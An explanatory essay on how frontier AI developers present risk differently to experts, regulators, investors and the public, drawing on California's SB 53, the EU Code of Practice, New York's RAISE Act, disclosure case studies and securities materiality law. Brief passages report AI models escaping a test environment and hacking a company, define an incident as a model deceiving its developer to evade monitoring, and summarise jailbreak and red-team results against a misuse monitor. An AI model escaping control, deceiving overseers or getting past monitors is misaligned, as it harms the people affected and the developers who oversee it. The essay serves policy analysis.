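# Telling Different Audiences Different Amounts About AI Risk: How Reports for Experts, Regulators, Investors and the Public Come to Disagree

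## Who is told what about an AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what the technology can do, such as the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The companies that train these models, usually called developers, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. They then report the results separately to different audiences. Researchers get a long technical report, regulators get filings, some of them confidential, and investors get a prospectus. Everyone else gets a launch announcement and perhaps a page of highlights.

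The full record is everything the developer knows about the model's risks and safeguards. Each of these documents presents part of that record to one audience. Leaving things out is not a fault in itself, since a page of highlights should be short. It becomes a problem when two people read different versions and come away with different ideas of the danger, and at least one of them cannot see the other's version.

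For years, developers decided for themselves which versions of a report to write. Laws in California and the European Union now decide part of this, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. Under these laws, developers produce some public documents and some secret ones, often about the same model.

### One model, many documents

Frontier companies commonly use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and during that time outsiders may not know that the models exist. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities useful in cyberattacks, in April 2026. By then it had been available inside the company for at least six weeks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for company safety teams by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

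One public document, the safety framework, already covers a model at that stage. It is the developer's standing policy on how to assess severe risks and which safeguards those risks trigger. Readers can learn from its thresholds and procedures what the developer promised to test for, but it need not contain findings about any particular model.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a launch post, which customers and journalists read. No law requires the post, and the developer chooses what goes in it, though the law bans misleading statements. The developer usually publishes a system card at the same time. This technical report covers the model's test results, risks and safeguards, and can run past a hundred pages.

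Anthropic also publishes a much shorter, simplified "model report" on its Transparency Hub, a website about its development and safety practices. The report picks out essential facts and evaluation results and makes it easier to compare models. *Building trust in AI*, an undated post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies), says Anthropic made the simplified report because standard model cards are technically comprehensive but often fail to get the key information across to non-specialists.

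Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose overall and mark any passages they have withheld. A developer that sells shares to the public, or is preparing to, writes a prospectus, as Anthropic has. Investors read a prospectus to learn what could lose them money, which only partly overlaps with what could harm other people.

| Version | Main readers | Who requires it | Who else may see it |
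|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, press | Nobody | Everyone |
| Simplified model report | Non-specialists | Nobody (Anthropic's own practice) | Everyone |
| System card, serving as transparency report | Researchers, customers, press | California; New York from 2027 | Everyone, minus redactions |
| Safety framework | Researchers, regulators | California; New York from 2027; EU Code | Everyone, minus redactions; the EU's AI Office gets it whole |
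| Risk report | Outside experts | The developer's own policy | Everyone, minus marked redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk | State office | California; New York from 2027 | Other officials, in some cases |
| Incident report | State office; AI Office | California; New York from 2027; EU Code | Other officials; in the US states, pooled figures go to lawmakers |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | EU Code | The public gets a summary, under conditions |
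| EU model documentation | AI Office, firms building on the model | EU AI Act | Nobody, unless the developer chooses |
| Training-data summary | Public, copyright holders | EU AI Act | Everyone |
| Prospectus | Investors | US securities law | Everyone, before the sale |

### California: two public documents and two private ones

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

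Nearly everything in the Act depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". A risk counts if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A danger of thirty deaths falls outside the definition, and so does a fall in the developer's share price, because the Act excludes lost equity value from property damage. A developer can therefore comply in full and still publish nothing about many harms that users or investors would care about.

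Two of the Act's documents are public. A large developer must publish a safety framework (the Act's term is "frontier AI framework") covering ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). It must follow the framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer decides how much detail the summary needs. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

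The private documents go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency for disaster response. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

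In California, the confidential version is not necessarily the fuller one, because the office receives a summary of the assessment while the company keeps the assessment itself. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties, and quarterly summaries are about thirteen weeks apart. A period of internal use as long as Mythos Preview's six weeks could therefore begin and end between two summaries without the developer having to file anything new with anyone.

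The public record contains two explanations for keeping the internal-use summaries secret. The Legislature reasoned in its closing findings that releasing such documents to the public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, legislators had also narrowed the bill in many ways to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. Both explanations can be true, but the safety concern better explains withholding particular passages than giving the public no version at all.

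The developer reports incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved.

Few events qualify under California's first AI safety law. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main event that counts without such harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law had not covered a hack involving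 OpenAI's technology, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

From January 2027, the office must send lawmakers and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, pooled information about incidents. Under the Act, employees who work on these risks may also report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, and their reports are also exempt from the public records law.

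### The European Union: the regulator first, the public perhaps

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", with extra duties for those that carry "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Most of the detail on reporting comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), whose safety and security chapter was finalized in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may show compliance with the Act in another way.

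The central document is the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires it to redact. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. Signatories update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, and attach a log of what changed and why.

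The report contains much more than companies normally publish. It describes each safety measure and its limitations, and outlines both the techniques the developer plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months and how future models may differ from present ones. The AI Office also receives the safety framework unredacted. The developer keeps further information ready in case the AI Office asks for it, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and evaluations.

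Anthropic uses "model report" for one of the least detailed accounts of a model, whereas the EU happens to use "Model Report" for one of the most detailed.

For the public, signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, such as one that has been through the whole assessment with an acceptable result and whose report the AI Office already holds. Published summaries describe the risk results and safeguards at a high level, leaving out anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

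California requires developers to publish a document at every major release, but its regulator routinely receives only a summary. In the EU, the regulator receives a nearly complete filing, and developers must publish a document only under certain conditions. When a large developer releases the same model in both places, California's requirement therefore sets the minimum that the public gets.

The two systems also define incidents differently. Under the Code, a signatory reports a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A company would therefore report a theft of weights that injured nobody to the EU, but ordinarily not to California. The two regulators could end up with different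 information about the same company, even if it misled neither of them.

Signatories of the Code also fill in a Model Documentation Form. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists its contents as licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training methods, data, computing power and energy. Different items go to different recipients, based on two annexes of the AI Act. Annex XI lists what the authorities may obtain, and Annex XII gives a shorter list for "downstream providers", the firms that build products on the model. Only the authorities' list includes energy consumption and the computing power used in training. Downstream firms normally get their part within 14 days of asking. The Code encourages but does not require developers to publish the documentation.

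The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The summary mainly lets copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out what kinds of material went into the model, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### New York, and the law as it stands in December 2026

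New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari et al., 2026) calls the two texts "substantially identical".

New York requires the same public framework and transparency report as California, and accepts a system card in the same way. The two states differ mostly in what the regulator gets. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. It must send its internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the filings and may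 share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing mentions only incident and employee reports. The New York office can also write rules, and may consider requiring further reports or publications. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

None of this binds anyone yet. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that developers could register from 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration mostly covers names, addresses and ownership, and includes no information about risk. Illinois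 has also passed a transparency law, which starts in 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states as a group.

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. The EU's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable the EU had set by summer 2025, the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

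California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November, presents recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting. Changing the duties in SB 53 would still take new legislation.

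### Reasons for different depths

Readability is the most innocent reason to write a shorter version. Few people will read a hundred pages on test methods, and *Building trust in AI* mentions the risk of information overload. But readability only justifies leaving out detail, not bad results, since reporting that a model crossed a danger threshold takes hardly more space than reporting that it didn't.

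Preventing misuse and protecting security are better reasons to withhold information. People could use an exact account of how testers got past a model's safeguards to do the same. Maheshwari and colleagues, for example, intend the insider-threat indicators in their proposed report mainly for confidential submission to regulators, not for the public summary. Trade secrets are another reason. The Model Report includes a description of a company's next six months of research, which few companies would provide where competitors could read it. Privacy is a reason to withhold the identities of employees who report their employer, as well as full accounts of incidents, which identify the people or groups harmed.

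Another argument for confidentiality is that a developer will probably write down fewer of its doubts if it expects to see them in the newspaper. The Code seems to have been drafted with this in mind, since it states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing and that the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories submit. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can hardly test it because they cannot read the filings to judge how frank they are.

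With separate versions, a developer could stress danger to a regulator whose help it wants, safety to its customers, and commercial promise to its investors, and each group would see a coherent document. Regulators are in the best position to notice, since they can read the public version next to the private one. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not to review the internal-use summaries or compare them with the system card. New York's text has the same gap.

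*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to check it. The study lists stronger capacity for evaluation and assessment among the things California still needs. So far, at least for the internal-use summaries, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose.

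Versions can also come to differ without anyone intending it. *Building trust in AI* criticizes the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for calling for similar information, such as evaluation methods, at inconsistent levels of detail. A safety team that answers five questionnaires in a year will word its answers differently each time. Partly for this reason, Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a guide that proposes one internal-use report to satisfy California, New York and the EU together. They also point out that the two state laws leave developers much discretion over what goes into such a report, so two companies with the same worries could file very different summaries.

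### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic, for example, describes the same risks in two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework for extreme risks, has guided its decisions on developing and releasing models since 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company also published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. This framework sets out tiers for judging a model's abilities in these areas and explains how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of it grew out of practices the company had followed for years.

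Anthropic uses the compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The older policy remains voluntary and reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

There is a decent case for separating a company's voluntary policy from its legally binding commitments. A company that could be fined for missing any target it publishes has a reason to publish only easy ones. In a voluntary policy, it can set harder targets and revise them as the science changes, without becoming legally liable for missing them.

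SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated its compliance framework as that document. In the same announcement, it praised the law for ensuring that developers cannot quietly abandon their commitments once competition intensifies. That protection clearly covers the compliance framework, where any material change needs a published justification. It probably does not cover the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, although one could argue that the policy also fits the Act's definition of a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to statements in any document, but breaking a voluntary promise does not necessarily mean that the promise was misleading when made.

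Suppose the voluntary policy promised a stronger safeguard than the compliance framework did for the same dangerous ability. Even if both documents were entirely accurate, someone who had read only the policy would count on a protection that the attorney general might have no power to enforce, and someone who had read only the framework would not know that the company had promised more.

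## Contradiction, half-truth, omission and honest shortening

Comparing Anthropic's two frameworks, or any two versions of a document, requires checking whether each sentence is true, what a reader concludes from each version, and what the developer knew when writing it.

Two versions contradict each other if they cannot both be true. If a launch post gives a model's refusal rate as 99% and the system card gives 84% for the same model on the same test, at least one figure is wrong. Outsiders can often find a contradiction by comparing the published documents, though they may need the full record to find out which figure is wrong.

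A version of a report is a half-truth if every sentence is true but a reasonable reader would draw a conclusion that the full record contradicts. "Experts spent a month attacking our safeguards" is a half-truth if they got through on the first day. Whether a version misleads depends partly on who reads it. A security engineer would ask how many attacks worked, while most customers would take the month of testing as good news.

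Here, a version omits something if it leaves out a material point, meaning one that a reasonable reader in that audience would want to know before making a judgment or decision. An omission doesn't always mislead. A page about a model's medical advice gives nobody a false idea of its hacking ability. But if the page is titled "Risks we found" and doesn't mention hacking, readers will assume that the testers found no hacking risk, and the omission becomes a half-truth. American securities law similarly distinguishes half-truths from pure silence.

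A version is a faithful summary if reading the full record would not reverse any conclusion its reader draws about risk. The record may make a conclusion more precise, for example by changing "about one time in six" to "40 times in 250".

None of these definitions includes intent. An employee can create a contradiction just by mistyping a number, and someone who is careful can deceive readers without contradicting anything.

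### Differences that only look like contradictions

Launch posts tend to be cheerful and system cards dry. A post can call a model "our safest yet" without contradicting a card that lists its weaknesses, if earlier models were worse. Tone becomes a problem only when it changes what people conclude, for instance when "safest yet" leads customers to believe the model is safe enough for a use the card warns against.

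Two reports can also differ because they were written at different times. A developer that reports a refusal rate of 84% in March and 93% in June, after more training, has not contradicted itself. But if the rate falls in June and the March page stays online without a date, people will read the old figure as current, and a summary that was faithful when written becomes misleading.

Statements about different objects are the easiest to confuse, because one product name can cover a snapshot from partway through training, the finished model, the model with its safeguards switched off, or the model with more computing time per question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released that February, has several examples. Outside evaluators tested a "near-final" version. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that red teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, tested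 the misuse monitor while it was attached to earlier models.

On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking appeared to do worse than its successors. OpenAI explained that the model had declined to answer, or had given only a safe partial answer, on 30% of the questions. When the company decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts such responses as successes so that they don't hide what the model can do. The same set of answers can therefore produce a lower score in a chart and a higher one in the safety decision. Both scores are correct, but a summary that quoted either without saying how refusals were counted would mislead.

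### A refusal rate in three sentences

Suppose a developer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and has room for one sentence about the results on its website. In 2,000 tests the user asks once, and the model refuses 1,982 times, or 99.1%. In another 250 tests the user rephrases or argues after the first refusal, and the model keeps refusing 210 times, or 84%. Altogether it refuses in 2,192 of 2,250 tests, or 97.4%.

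| Public sentence | Is it true? | Success rate a reader would expect for a persistent user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests." | Only if "requests" means single ones | About 1 in 100 | Half-truth at best |
| "The model refused 97% of harmful requests in our tests." | Yes | About 3 in 100 | Half-truth |
| "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests made once, but 84% when the user persists." | Yes | 16 in 100, as in the tests | Faithful |

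Adding the word "single" would make the first sentence strictly true, but it would leave out the result for persistent users. I doubt many non-specialists would guess that asking again makes success almost eighteen times as likely.

The pooled figure in the second sentence depends on how many tests of each kind the developer chose to run, although the sentence looks more honest because it uses all the data and gives a lower number. The figure is a weighted average, (2,000 × 99.1% + 250 × 84%) ÷ 2,250. With 2,000 tests of each kind, the same model would have scored under 92%. With 20,000 single requests and the same 250 persistent users, it would have scored 98.9%. A developer could therefore raise its headline figure without changing the model.

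The model refuses 99.1% of the time when a user asks once and 84% of the time when a user keeps trying, so the pooled figure of 97.4% doesn't describe either kind of user. Tests with persistent users make up a ninth of the total but 40 of the 58 failures, and people who badly want help with a weapon are likely to persist. The pooled figure would be useful for estimating how many harmful requests succeed overall if real users persisted about as often as the testers did, but it would still mislead anyone worried about a determined attacker.

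The third sentence leaves out a lot, including the number of tests. There were only 250, so the margin of error on the 84% is about four and a half points either way, which would hardly change anyone's view. The effect of repeated attempts might change it. If each new conversation gave a persistent user an independent 16% chance of success, ten conversations would produce at least one success more than 80% of the time. If the developer had tested this and found that result, the sentence would need to include it.

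Half-truths can also exaggerate danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent about ten hours manually attacking GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards and built a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past them. OpenAI reported a "pass@200" success rate of 0.778, meaning the jailbreak worked at least once in 200 tries on about 78% of the test requests. A summary saying "the jailbreak works 78% of the time" would make the result sound far worse than it was.

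### A chart, a leaderboard and a mathematics score

At the livestreamed launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of how often its models behaved deceptively in tests. For coding tasks, GPT-5's deception rate was labeled 50.0% and that of o3, an earlier model, 47.4%. Yet GPT-5's bar was the shorter one, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's written launch post gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%.

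The label's 50.0% and the post's 16.5% contradict each other because both were given for the same model on the same test. Viewers who trusted the label would have thought GPT-5 slightly more deceptive than o3, whereas readers of the post learned that it was about a third as deceptive. The bar was drawn short, which matched the post's figure. The mistaken label made the company's new model look worse.

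Another chart in the livestream, showing scores on the programming test SWE-bench, had the opposite fault. Its labels correctly gave 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for the older GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* said the chart gave an at-a-glance impression of total dominance, when GPT-5 was only slightly ahead of o3. If a bar's height counts as a statement, the chart contradicted itself. For viewers who saw it for a few seconds, it was closer to a half-truth, because the bars gave a misleading picture of accurate numbers.

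OpenAI apologized, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed staff who "were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. The explanation is believable, partly because one of the errors hurt the company, but it doesn't change what people concluded from either chart.

Meta used the name Llama 4 Maverick for two different versions of a model. When it released the model in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but the version people could download was different. When LMArena added the downloadable version about a week later, it ranked around 32nd.

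The two rankings don't contradict each other, because they belong to different models. The announcement was still a half-truth for anyone choosing a model to download. The phrase "experimental chat version" made it literally true, but few readers would have understood from it that Meta had tuned that model to please voters and was not releasing it. Adding that the released model had not been tested on the leaderboard would have fixed this.

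The same confusion can affect safety evaluations. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing risk evaluations therefore applied. It later said further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers from this that the updated Deep Think already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Google's first answer was false. The timing and the jump in scores make the inference reasonable, though they don't prove it.

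When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that developed the benchmark, tested the newly released o3 and got about 10%.

At least three things had changed between the two tests. The released o3 was a different version, which OpenAI had tuned for everyday use and speed. The December test used a great deal of computing power per question. Epoch also used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. Both scores can therefore be correct. OpenAI had mentioned the heavy computing in December, so its claim was fair for the model it tested then. The claim became misleading in April, when customers got a model with the same name and could easily assume it would score the same.

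### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. This case is harder because the two sides disagree about what one of the documents means.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. One of its tables lists each ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. For a model with High cybersecurity ability, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment means a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

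At the start of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it explained that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal risks. In a note, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

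The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests or in the judgement of OpenAI's internal experts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

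The framework's text partly supports each side. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy does appear in the table, but in the column describing the risk. The safeguards column has no such condition, and the drafters could have put it there, since that column limits other safeguards to particular uses. A separate table supports OpenAI's reading, because it calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy also reaches High in any tracked area. If High cyber ability were enough by itself, that rule would add little for cybersecurity.

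Whether the card contradicts the framework depends on which reading is right, but the half-truth test depends only on what a reasonable reader would have concluded. In April 2025, before the dispute, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber ability, qualified with the word "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view. OpenAI acknowledged that its wording "could give the impression" its critics had taken from it. On OpenAI's own account, the framework had led careful readers to expect a protection that the company did not think it had promised. That is enough for a half-truth, even if OpenAI acted in good faith and complied with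 the law.

OpenAI's reply also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no robust way to measure. The evidence in the card is mixed. A US government testing center saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI described its own network-attack tests as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a demanding set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. Because OpenAI could not rule out High cyber ability, it assumed that the model had it. Yet it proceeded as though the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it could not reliably measure that either.

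Shorter accounts of the same release differed in how certain they sounded. In a post reported by Fortune (2026), Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while in the card OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this and was treating the model as High as a precaution. Someone who read only the post would have thought the question was settled, though this mistake would have erred on the side of caution. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, keeps the uncertainty with the word "treating" in "the first model we are treating as High".

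No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the Midas Project's allegation. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements, including California's. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the Preparedness Framework as future work.

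By then the dispute had revived. In July two other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* That is a fair question about the newer models, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, a different model tested five months earlier.

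In November the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, about the testing behind the July attack, that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The wording is similar to the February accusation, but the complaint does not settle that earlier dispute.

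### Whether any summary can pass

Every summary omits something that might have changed somebody's mind. If that were enough to fail the test, every summary would fail, and the test could not distinguish good summaries from deceptive ones.

An omission misleads when it changes what readers conclude, and most facts can be left out without doing that. Red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex's misuse monitor. In one campaign they submitted 21 attacks meant to work on every harmful request in a small sample, and six of them did. In the other they found 132 confirmed cases where the monitor should have blocked something and didn't. A summary could replace all these numbers with "Testers found several ways past the monitor, and we are fixing them." Readers would lose detail but still have the right idea. "Experts tested the monitor for more than 3,500 hours" is just as short, but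 it would leave many people believing that the monitor had withstood the attacks.

A stronger form of the objection is that readers differ. An engineer deciding whether to rely on the monitor would want to know OpenAI's observation that more skilled teams broke it faster, but an ordinary customer probably wouldn't. The definitions therefore refer to a reasonable reader in a given audience. People will disagree about what is reasonable in borderline cases, but the sentence about 3,500 hours isn't borderline for either reader.

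A developer could pass the test for a faithful summary by telling people almost nothing, since neither a blank page nor "We tested the model and the results were mixed" leads anyone to a false conclusion. The test must therefore be combined with the check for omissions. A good summary leaves readers with no conclusion the record would overturn and omits nothing material.

Only someone with the full record can apply both checks properly. OpenAI describes the card's section on cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. Outsiders found the problem with the table by comparing the card with the published framework. They cannot compare the card with the internal report, so they have to trust OpenAI that nothing in it would change their conclusions.

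## Which omissions matter: materiality and misleading statements

American courts have spent decades deciding which missing facts matter to a reader, mostly in shareholder lawsuits, and they call such facts material. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, prohibits a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or from leaving one out if its other statements would mislead without it. None of the leading cases involves AI, but an AI developer that sells shares falls under the same law, and SB 53 uses much of the same vocabulary.

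### The total mix

The basic test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and proposed to buy all of TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued over what it left out. An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this standard far too easy to meet. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important because it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The justices feared that under a lower standard, managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

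The shareholder has to show only that the fact would have been important to the decision, not that anyone would have voted differently. A summary can therefore omit something material even if the missing fact would not change any conclusion about risk. For example, if a developer had refused one of its three outside testers access to the finished model, a reader would want to know that, even though she might still think the model safe.

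One omission in the case was that National's president chaired TSC's board. The statement had prominently disclosed that National held a 34% stake and had nominated five of TSC's ten directors. Because readers already knew these main facts, the Court would not call the extra detail plainly material. If the companies had hidden the stake and the nominees, the Court would have called the statement misleading outright, whether or not National actually controlled TSC.

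Another omission concerned an investment bank's favorable opinion of the deal. The statement cited the opinion, which mentioned a "substantial premium" over the market price of TSC's shares, but left out an assumption behind it. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and the bank had assumed a warrant price of about $3.50 when the market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that using the bank's figure reduced the premium on common shares from 22% to 2%. The companies answered that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that the premium over the early October price was 14% even at the lower warrant price. The justices left the dispute for trial. A developer whose system card quotes an outside evaluator's verdict without the assumption behind it invites the same dispute over how much the assumption changes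 the result and which baseline to use.

### Probability and magnitude

It is hard to tell whether a reasonable reader would care about a risk that may never materialize. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar uncertainty about merger talks in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, and in December 1978 its board accepted an offer from Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". A small company that is bought effectively ceases to exist, so merger talks can become material early, even though most such talks probably fail. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations are evidence of how likely the deal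 was.

Basic wanted a simpler rule, under which talks stay immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure. Supporters of that rule argued that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting an appeals judge, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Supporters also argued that negotiations need secrecy. The Court said the need for secrecy might affect whether a company has a duty to speak, but not whether the information is important. Similarly, a developer may have a good reason not to publish how its testers got help with a pathogen, but that reason doesn't make the finding any less material.

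The Court also refused to treat a trivial fact as material just because a company had denied it. In 2011, as the law firm Proskauer explains, it rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of side effects could be material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. By the same logic, an AI developer could not dismiss three alarming episodes in ten thousand test runs merely because they were few.

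Companies sometimes win under this flexible standard. According to Simpson Thacher (2018), a federal appeals court applied the *Basic* test and found an energy company's preliminary merger talks immaterial.

### A one-in-ten-thousand disaster

Suppose an AI developer worth $300 billion is writing a prospectus, and its staff know three things that nobody outside the company does.

| Undisclosed fact | Chance within a year | Result if it happens | Expected deaths | Expected loss of company value |
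|---|---|---|---|---|
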